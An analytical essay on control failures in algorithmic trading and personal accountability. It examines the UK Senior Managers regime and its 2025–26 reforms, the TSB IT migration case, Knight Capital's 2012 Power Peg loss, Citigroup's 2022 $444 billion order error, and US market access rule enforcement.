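Neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to have published a sanction against a Senior Manager for failing to supervise trading algorithms. Both regulators fined Citigroup's London trading firm over its 2022 error but announced no penalty for any individual. Investigations into individuals usually stay private unless they lead to a sanction, so the lack of published cases does not show that no Senior Manager was investigated.

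In 2013 the FCA fined Michael Coscia, an American trader, about $900,000 for manipulating the oil futures market with a program that placed orders he intended to cancel. He was fined for a scheme he had designed himself, not for careless supervision, and the case predates the SM&CR.

The closest technology case came from retail banking. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new IT platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling.

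The platform came from a sister company in the group that owned TSB. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised this supplier properly. He relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB had tested those assurances enough. The PRA based the case on a conduct rule for Senior Managers that also uses the reasonable steps standard. The case settled, so no tribunal examined the PRA's reasoning.

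A head of trading who accepts a vendor's word that its algorithm is safe would be in a similar position. However, TSB had months to question its supplier before the migration. A Senior Manager whose algorithm fails after a routine update has a better argument that the warning signs did not call for personal attention.

### Does personal liability improve supervision?

Personal liability should help because a Senior Manager who may have to defend past decisions has a reason to ask for evidence that the controls work. It also makes it harder for the trading, risk and technology teams to blame each other. The US counterpart, the chief executive's yearly certification under the market access rule, is narrower, and Knight Capital's was defective.

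The survey evidence is favourable but weak. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to give their supervisor a positive answer, and the question was about behaviour rather than the number of failures.

Economic history offers better evidence that liability changes bankers' behaviour. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marriage-property laws shielded part of newly married bankers' household wealth. Banks run by managers who married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression that followed. But those bankers risked far more of their own wealth than a UK Senior Manager does, and they made lending decisions rather than supervising trading programs.

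The complaint about paperwork applies most strongly to the certification tier. Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation on the regime wanted certification removed from statute. Firms with many certified staff reported thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already documented. The respondents were mainly firms and their trade associations, which would save money if certification were removed. Still, an annual check that a person is fit and proper does little to establish whether they understand a particular algorithm.

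Under the regime, people may also be blamed even if they could not have intervened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A trader who gets 50 alerts a day is at risk of this, because it is easy to say in hindsight that he or she should have taken more care over the one that mattered. The case for personal liability is much stronger for Senior Managers than for traders, because Senior Managers can hire staff, tighten limits and refuse new deployments.

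Several firms told HM Treasury that personal liability also deters candidates for senior roles, particularly those from the United States. This suggests that executives take the threat seriously, even though the regulators have rarely acted on it.

### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA opened consultations on simplifying the regime, and they now aim to halve its burden. The Treasury proposed to remove certification from the Financial Services and Markets Act and let the regulators decide what should replace it. It received 58 responses and confirmed the plan on 22 April 2026. A small minority had objected that certification supports accountability below the Senior Managers, and that standards could diverge without it, especially at smaller firms.

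The regulators published a first set of rule changes on the same day, and most took effect two days later. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists changes to statements of responsibilities, regulatory references and the thresholds at which the "enhanced" regime applies to a firm. BVRLA's *FCA confirms SM&CR Certification Regime update* (2026) explains that since 10 July firms no longer have to certify the same person for several overlapping functions. Katten's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) puts the resulting cut in certification roles at about 15%. A head of trading who also approves algorithms may now need one certification instead of two.

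The larger change, repealing the certification regime, needs an act of Parliament. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Services and Markets Bill* lists the repeal among its provisions. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, Lord Sikka, a Labour peer, cited the weakening of the SM&CR as an example of dismantling the reforms that followed the 2008 crash. The Lords passed the bill, and it had reached committee stage in the Commons by 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

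On 22 October the regulators proposed using their new freedom to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, who perform some 261,000 certification functions. The FCA estimates that the whole package would cut firms' yearly compliance costs by £229.9 million, or about 53%. Recamara (2026) reports in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* that insurers' representatives want the package sooner.

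Firms would still have to check that relevant staff are competent and suitable. But for most staff below Senior Manager, they would report a disciplinary case to the regulator only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and could take up to 14 months to report it. If a firm gave someone a first written warning for approving a badly tested algorithm, the FCA might never hear of it. EconoTimes reports that the FCA acknowledges the proposals could leave regulators with less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

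Some firms could also appoint certain Senior Managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers warned that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Reducing delay is a fairly weak argument for the change, since the FCA already decides 94.7% of applications within two months. Managers appointed this way would still be subject to the duty of responsibility.

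The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to apply the new rules in the second half of that year if the bill passes. Until the new rules apply, people who approve algorithms still need their certificates. Afterwards, RTS 6 would still require a designated person to authorise each deployment. Losing certification would matter more at a small trading firm whose head of risk is certified but not a senior manager, because that person would then be subject only to the conduct rules that apply to almost everyone.

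## Knight Capital and the 97 emails nobody acted on

Knight Capital, a broker-dealer in Jersey City, handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, a fault in one of its order routers cost it more than $460 million. The fullest public account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

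### Old code on the eighth server

The router, called SMARS, received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to trading venues. It once had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and didn't retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

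Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) prepared to launch a scheme offering better prices to small investors. The SEC had approved it only about a month before the launch date of 1 August 2012. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes to NYSE trading rules that year, which kept trading firms busy updating their systems.

Knight wrote new SMARS code for the scheme and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. To activate the new code, it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server that might receive a flagged order.

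From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

### The morning of 1 August

Some customers' orders that day were meant for trading before the market opened at 9:30. SMARS processed these orders, and at about 8:01 another Knight system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff by 9:30.

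When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new scheme's orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

NYSE officials soon noticed unusual price swings. They phoned Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times before deciding to shut the firm off, according to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's staff searched eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*.

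While Knight's staff were searching for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made matters worse, because customers' orders still carried the flag, and those servers, now back on the old code, began running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

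Other investors got better or worse prices as a result. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14 (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). NYSE cancelled the most extreme trades in Wizzard and five other stocks, but Knight had to honour the rest.

### Why the emails failed

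The SEC found that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, that staff generally did not review them, and that Knight had no procedure for using them to monitor its systems. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the fault.

The wording of the emails probably made the danger harder to see. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so some recipients may never have heard of it, and a message that an obsolete function is disabled sounds reassuring. Only a reader who knew that the function should no longer have been on any server could have recognized the problem.

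In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw also asked whether the system had sent such emails before, whether the recipients trusted them, and whether the text gave an engineer enough to act on. Ignoring the 97 emails would be an ordinary response if staff received hundreds of harmless rejection messages every week, but much harder to excuse if these were the first in years. The SEC's findings don't settle which was the case.

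The emails would probably have met RTS 6's five-second limit for alerts, since the system sent them in real time. But Article 16 covers alerts about unexpected trading, and these came from a system that reported rejected orders. A firm could meet the deadline for everything it had classified as an alert and still fail to act on its most useful warning.

### The people who were watching

At the market open, some senior staff noticed large positions building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a parent order. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after trades had happened.

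PMON was poorly suited to an emergency. It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's financial exposure and did not show account limits, so a viewer had to remember the 33 Account's $2 million limit. During heavy trading, it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. It couldn't block orders, even when a position passed its limit.

The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible. Someone watching PMON could therefore see that something was badly wrong without knowing how large the problem was or what to switch off.

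Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident, so it relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. The team focused on diagnosing the fault, although deciding whether to disconnect SMARS was more urgent.

Allspaw defends Knight's engineers for removing the new code from the seven servers, since rolling back to the last version known to work is a normal response when a release goes wrong. That seems fair. But the old version had worked only because no orders carried the flag, so rolling back was safe only if Knight also stopped accepting flagged orders.

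Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. SMARS had no similar control, and Knight's reviews under the market access rule had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The first review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it was poorly suited to finding missing ones.

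### How the money was lost

Dividing the loss by 45 minutes gives about $10 million a minute, a figure the press published the next day. This figure is only rough, because much of the loss came later. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, reported that Knight appeared to have lost the money when it sold overvalued shares back to the market. Knight's first estimate of $440 million was slightly below the SEC's final figure.

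Knight's own orders had pushed prices against it. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, studied a trading glitch at a high-frequency market maker that matches Knight's. Stocks in which the firm built up large positions moved by about 4% during the glitch and took a day to return to normal. On Knight's combined position of $6.65 billion, a 4% reversal would cost about $266 million. The cost would be lower if Knight made many of the trades before prices had moved that far.

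That leaves a large part of the loss to explain. Some of it probably came from selling in a hurry. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount. Some may also have come from the trading itself. International Business Times reported an early theory from Nanex, a market data firm, that the program repeatedly bought at the higher quoted price and sold at the lower one, about 40 times a second in one stock. The theory is weaker evidence because Nanex based it on market data before the SEC published its findings.

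The pace of trading also varied. In the analysis by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, total NYSE volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The gap peaked at 9:58, nearly half an hour after the opening. The removal of the new code may explain part of that acceleration, though the SEC doesn't say when it was removed. Knight therefore probably lost less per minute early on than it did on average, so a quick stop would have saved more than the average loss per minute suggests.

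Knight survived the week because a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. One of them, the trading firm Getco, merged with Knight the following year.

### Breaches and penalty

This was the first case the SEC brought under the market access rule, as the SEC (2013) announced in October 2013. It found these failures:

- Knight had no adequate check on orders at the point where they left SMARS for the market.
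- It had no firm-wide capital threshold that automatically blocked orders.
- Its procedures for installing code and responding to incidents were inadequate.
- Its written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong.
- Its regular reviews did not properly test whether the controls were effective.
- Its chief executive's certification for 2012 did not say what the rule required.
- It mislabelled short sales, and sold shares short without first arranging to borrow them.

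The certification stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls and procedures complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. The chief executive believed that he was certifying compliance, and eight senior employees had signed a report to him that contained a similar mistake. Better wording would have prevented nothing, because Knight's controls and procedures did not comply and a correctly worded certificate would have been false.

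The finding about reviews is more serious. In October 2011, one of Knight's market-making desks had used leftover test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether it could block bad orders from its other systems. It did not add the desk to the written description of its controls until July 2012.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine probably added little to the deterrent effect of nearly losing the company.

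### Which duty would have stopped it?

Knight's 4 million executions over 45 minutes averaged about 1,480 a second, and its unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The table uses those averages, which probably overstate the damage in the first few minutes. The settings are illustrative, except for the 33 Account's actual limit of $2 million.

| Safeguard | When it would have acted | Faulty trading by then |
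|---|---|---|
| Second person checks all eight servers | Before 1 August | None |
| Staff treat the emails as alerts | From 8:01 | None, if they find the cause by 9:30 |
| Software compares orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | When the first parent order is overfilled | Very little |
| The $2 million limit blocks further orders | Within a second | About $2 million |
| Firm-wide limit of $200 million blocks further orders | After about 80 seconds | $200 million |
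| Throttle of 1,000 executions per parent order | At a different moment for each order | At most 212,000 executions, about 5% of the total |
| Five-second alert | At 9:30:05 | About 7,400 executions and $12 million, still rising |
| Kill switch, one minute after NYSE's first call | At 9:36 | About 530,000 executions and $890 million |

A second reviewer is the easiest safeguard to add, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the episode. But a reviewer who trusted the technician's list of servers might have checked only the seven on it and approved them. The sign-off that RTS 6 now requires would have helped only if the person signing had checked what was actually on the servers.

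Comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it is a better protection, because it does not depend on anyone foreseeing how the router might fail. Knight's other checks came earlier in the chain and examined the parent orders, which were valid. Its 9.5% price collar did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the opening, and it would not have blocked orders in a stock whose price had moved by less than that.

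A throttle's effectiveness would have depended on what Knight counted. SMARS alone handled about 1% of trading in listed US shares, so a cap on its total executions would have had to be very high. A throttle on parent orders would have counted only 212. Knight could have set a much tighter cap on the executions of each parent order.

A firm-wide limit of $2 billion, ten times the one in the table, would have let the router run for more than 13 minutes. A hard block at the 33 Account's $2 million limit might have stopped normal trading on busy days, because that account collected unmatched trades from several systems, even though the limit looks ideal in hindsight.

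A five-second alert would have kept the loss small if trading had stopped as soon as it came. But senior staff had already seen the positions building up at the opening, so the alert would have added little to what they knew, and they had no rule for what to do next.

A kill switch that blocked new orders as well as cancelling open ones could have prevented most of the loss, even if used at 9:36. Knight's final loss was about 7% of its unwanted position, and at that rate a position of $890 million would have cost about $61 million. The true figure would probably have been lower, because a smaller position is easier to sell.

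Disconnecting the whole firm would have turned away every customer, which may explain some of the hesitation. But Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day, and the faulty router lost that much every 27 seconds on average. Shutting down for the day without knowing the cause would have cost far less than staying connected, even if it annoyed some customers. Knight ended up telling clients to send their orders elsewhere that day anyway.

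### Attention or design?

Knight's staff received emails for almost an hour and a half before the opening, and then telephone calls from the exchange, so their inattention can look like the cause of the failure. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, encouraged this view when he said the next day, "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things."

Allspaw objects that this kind of explanation relies on hindsight. The emails look like obvious warnings to people who know they pointed to the fault, but the staff had to pick them out from everything else they received that morning. He also thinks that terms such as "reasonably designed" invite regulators to judge a control by its outcome, so Knight's controls would have passed as adequate the day before the failure.

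He is largely right about the emails and the missing double-check, but not about the capital threshold. The market access rule required a firm-wide threshold that blocked orders, and an inspector could have found in July 2012 that Knight had none. The SEC dated the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the accident. In the comments on Kitchen Soap, a reader who signed as JC similarly argued that order routers behave unexpectedly so often that firms need independent gateways to limit the damage.

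The finance professor J. R. Varma disputes part of this in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* on jrvarma.in. He considers the missing second reviewer perhaps the least serious failure and the untested change in 2005 the worst. He also doubts that SMARS needed its own controls. Code that receives instructions only from other code, he argues, does not normally repeat the other code's checks, just as a program does not ask for a password at every step.

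Varma's ranking of the failures is persuasive, but the comparison with passwords isn't, because a password check examines what comes in. The SMARS router created new orders, and no check on the 212 parent orders could show that it had turned them into millions of child orders.

Accidents also tend to lead people towards the wrong remedy. In experiments described by Morris, Moore and Sim in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, many participants who had first thought about what might have prevented an accident then chose remedies aimed at human error, even where those remedies were not otherwise appealing. In Knight's case, the thought that someone could have prevented the losses by reading the emails leads easily to an instruction to read more emails.

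Sociologists have had a version of this disagreement for longer, and Min and Borch (2022) apply it to financial markets in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that serious failures are inevitable in systems where parts interact unexpectedly and people have little time to intervene. Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, finds that good practice can prevent accidents for long periods, partly because staff look for small failures and act on them early.

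Before 9:30, Knight had time to investigate, and it might well have found the eighth server if it had taken odd emails seriously on the day of a new release. After 9:30, the router worked much faster than any person could. INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* argued that the speed of the computers left little time to stop them. That is true of the first few seconds, but it can't explain why the trading continued for 45 minutes.

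Overall, the design failure explains the episode better than inattention does. People noticed the problem at the opening and the exchange called within minutes, but Knight's staff had a monitor that could not stop orders and no guidance on when to disconnect. Even the emails were partly a design problem, since someone had decided what they would say, who would receive them and that they would not count as alerts.

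A requirement to read every rejection email would have addressed only the last fault, as Knight's response to the test-data loss in 2011 did. The next fault might have produced a different message or none at all. A block on orders leaving the router would have worked even if nobody had been warned.

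## Citigroup's 2022 error and enforcement since Knight

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million. Both of its UK regulators investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the times of these events almost to the minute.

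### The wrong box

A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in those shares, so the trader planned to hedge part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares. It was a UK bank holiday, and a spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order management system.

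The system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the units box. This created a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries. Because one unit was worth about $7,684, the basket was worth more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader then checked the size in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

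At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The most useful one, a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom. It didn't show the basket's size, because the system couldn't calculate it without the missing price. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft blocks with one click. The trader overrode them without scrolling down.

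A second pop-up then showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The FCA fairly criticises the design of the first pop-up, a list of 711 lines, and argues that good pop-ups make traders pause and reflect. But the trader also clicked through the second pop-up, a short table showing the correct total, so a better first warning might not have changed the outcome. Habit may partly explain why the trader clicked through both. After a smaller incident on the same desk in 2020, a trader who had closed a limit warning indicated that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data.

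### What the limits stopped

The order management system had two relevant hard blocks, which cancelled any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. They stopped 58 of the 349 orders in the basket. Because they checked each order separately, blocking those 58 did not prevent the trader from sending the other 291, which together were worth more than 3,000 times the intended trade.

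A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but Citigroup had never extended it to London. Another hard block, on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume, would also have stopped the whole basket, but it covered orders sent directly to the router and not those sent through Citigroup's execution algorithms, as this basket was.

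The basket then reached CitiSmart, the system that runs those algorithms. The trader had chosen a VWAP algorithm, which was set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. In just under 14 minutes, it sold less than 1% of what it had accepted. The choice of algorithm probably saved Citigroup from a far larger loss.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
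| Hard blocks stop the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The rest go to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refuses some of them | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart accepts the others | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspends orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sells shares before the trader cancels | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The table shows why accounts of the case differ on the amount blocked. The hard blocks alone stopped $248 billion. The FCA's public summary gives $255 billion because it also counts the seven orders that CitiSmart refused. The higher figure slightly overstates how well Citigroup's controls worked, because CitiSmart refused those orders for missing data or market holidays, not for their size. Neither figure includes the $163 billion that CitiSmart suspended later, since those orders had already begun to trade.

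One of the controls that suspended orders had become too loose to have much effect. It stopped trading in a share once the price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for the next two years. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders.

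Within days of the error, Citigroup returned that control to 5% and cut the hard block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. It also gave the London desk a hard block on baskets at $4 billion, the same level as New York's. That limit is still 69 times the size of the intended trade. If a trader typed an extra zero and created a $580 million basket, the average order in it would be worth less than $2 million, and neither block would stop it. Citigroup would still depend heavily on the trader reading the warning for errors of that size.

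### The teams that should have noticed

CitiSmart produced 284 alerts between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, one for each order worth more than $25 million, so slow alerts were not the problem. Staff could see on a monitoring screen that all the alerts came from the same desk and trader.

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched this screen. It had a vacancy that Citigroup had spent a year trying to fill, and on 2 May scheduled leave left the desk unstaffed. At 08:48, eight minutes before the first alerts, it handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually monitored clients' orders and had little experience of monitoring suspensions of the bank's own orders.

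The person covering the screen did not escalate any of the 284 alerts. The desk also failed to report that CitiSmart was suspending a large number of orders. When European shares began to fall, its staff called other trading desks, searched the newswires for the cause, and answered questions from clients who had noticed the fall. They learned of Citigroup's involvement from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

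Citigroup had set up another team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, in 2018 to provide the independent real-time monitoring that the rules require. The team relied on a program called HALO to select alerts from the trading systems. CitiSmart generated 234 suspension alerts of the kind the team watched for, but HALO filtered out 226 of them, so the team saw eight and missed most of the value at stake. At 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, the team emailed the Electronic Execution desk. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

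HALO's filter removed repeated alerts, but it also hid how many orders had been suspended. Filtering is sensible in principle, since few people could read 234 messages in a few minutes. However, a single line showing 234 suspended orders from one trader would have taken less time to read than the eight alerts did. Citigroup could have found the fault by running a large number of test alerts through HALO at once.

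The trader discovered the error partly by luck, after opening a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The screen should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion in shares. Instead, it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. According to the PRA, the trader discovered the error about 15 minutes after entering the order.

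Citigroup sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares a second. At that pace, it sold about $350 million between the trader's first look at the risk screen and the successful cancellation. If the covering desk had reached the trader within two minutes of the alerts and the trader had cancelled immediately, the total would have been about $210 million.

The episode supports the requirement in RTS 6 that both the trader in charge and an independent function monitor trading. The trader recognised the problem at once because they knew what position to expect. The two monitoring teams had more alerts but knew less about what the desk was trying to do.

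### Four years of warnings

The PRA dated Citigroup's breaches from April 2018, and its notice describes three earlier incidents. The first was in May 2018, when a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff on the Electronic Execution desk noticed the rejected purchase order and resent 2 million shares of it with no price limit, but they did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Citigroup's monitoring system had not linked the two orders and did not rank alerts by size.

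The 2020 incident caused only a minor loss. A software update meant for clients' orders had also put price limits on the bank's own trades, and nobody had told the trading desk.

In May 2021, Citigroup's router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share, more than a million in total, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a check that it considered redundant, and a software bug had disabled other controls at the same time, including the one that blocked duplicate orders. The monitoring staff received no alert because the disabled control generated the alerts. One fault can disable both monitoring and limits if they depend on the same software.

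Internal auditors had also found some of the weaknesses that mattered on 2 May. In August 2020 they reported that nobody in Citigroup's European share-trading business checked whether traders were right to override soft blocks, including those in the order system the trader later used. That November they tested controls on the Delta One business, which included the trader's desk, and judged only 61% of them effective. In September 2021 they concluded that Citigroup needed to extend its independent real-time monitoring.

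Traders could also change limits without approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in a system that quoted prices to clients about 985 times. They did not know they needed permission.

The PRA had also called Citigroup's control environment a key risk in 2019 and 2020, and told the firm in 2021 that its controls still fell short. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself in response, found weaknesses on all 11 issues in the letter, and planned 59 improvements. The PRA pressed the firm on preventive controls again in January 2022, three months before the error.

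By the end of May 2022, Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found, and it kept the PRA informed of its progress. But London still lacked a control that another Citigroup desk had used for nine years. General feedback about preventive controls evidently did not expose that gap. A simple table comparing every desk's hard blocks across New York and London might have.

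Better testing could also have helped. Citigroup tested each system separately and never followed a trade through all of them. A test in which someone overrode the order system's soft blocks, as a careless trader might, would have shown how much of an oversized basket could reach the market.

### Three regulators, three fines

The FCA fined the London firm £27,766,200 in May 2024, and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. Mondo Visione's *The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited (CGML)* (2024) gives the combined total as £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

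The FCA found breaches of two of its general principles, one requiring skill, care and diligence and the other effective management and control. It also found a breach of MAR 7A.3.2, which requires algorithmic trading firms to have appropriate limits and systems that prevent erroneous orders. The PRA found breaches of three similar general rules, on diligence, risk management and organisation. It also found breaches of two specific rules on algorithmic trading, one covering limits and erroneous orders and the other covering testing and monitoring. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

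Both regulators started from revenue when calculating their fines. The FCA took 15% of the £480.8 million the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its hard block on baskets. The PRA took 25% of the £242 million the business had earned in 2021. Each then reduced its figure, partly because of the other's fine. A firm deciding whether to install a missing control therefore has to consider the income of the whole business, which can be much larger than the likely loss from one bad order.

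Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt-based affiliate, which was also involved in the events, €12.975 million. BaFin's *Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) cites the German version of the duties on limits and erroneous orders. The affiliate had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to the London firm (RTTNews, *BaFin Imposes Administrative Fine On Citigroup Global Markets Europe*, 2024) but remained responsible for it. According to BaFin, the maximum penalty was €5 million or 10% of total revenue, so the fine must have relied on the revenue limit.

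An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting. The regulators differ in how directly they link this fall to the error. The UK notices say only that the fall coincided with the sale, while Banking Dive reported that BaFin blamed the control failures for the crash. The timing makes a causal link very likely, especially as trading was thin on the holiday.

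### Cases in the United States

In August 2013, two months before the SEC announced its case against Knight Capital, Goldman Sachs made a large trading error of its own, which its monitoring staff made worse.

Goldman had installed new software to match its own options orders with clients' orders. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned conditional orders, which should have stayed inside the firm, into about 16,000 live orders priced at $1. Goldman's circuit breakers detected the unusual rate of messages and blocked them. An employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, then lifted the blocks manually. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that the employee believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. Mission Control did not know about the new software, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman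 Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015).

Goldman staff kept lifting the blocks for two minutes after the market opened, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. Goldman could have lost up to $500 million, but exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, and it lost about $38 million. Its price checks were also much looser before the opening than during normal hours. In a separate failure, Goldman calculated its capital use only every 30 minutes and could not automatically stop orders that exceeded its threshold.

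Merrill Lynch set its order limits so high that they could hardly ever take effect. In a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of normal trading. Its orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly fell by 99%. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) described Merrill Lynch's $12.5 million penalty as the highest yet under the market access rule. It also listed penalties of $5 million for Latour Trading and $2.44 million for Wedbush.

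Morgan Stanley had a reasonable credit limit for its client Rochdale Securities, but the SEC (2014) penalised the bank because a rogue trader at Rochdale had exceeded it. The trader bought about $525 million of Apple shares in a day against a limit of $200 million, according to Financial Advisor's *Morgan Stanley to Pay $4 Million in SEC Rogue Trader Case*.

The most recent case is much smaller. Nasdaq Texas, an exchange, fined TD Securities for deficient controls from November 2021 to April 2026, first at Cowen and then at TD Securities, which took Cowen over. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that one limit allowed orders of up to five times a stock's average daily volume. The firm also had no system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. Cowen had settled with four self-regulatory organisations over the same two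 faults in September 2023. It told them that it had fixed the faults or was fixing them, but it had not fixed them.

FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* says that neither firm had a relevant disciplinary history, which is hard to reconcile with those settlements. It also says that the firm had no adequate system for reviewing overrides until July 2025, nearly two years after Cowen settled.

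In the table, weak procedures for changing software count as a testing failure. A dash means the announcements and reports give no loss figure for the firm.

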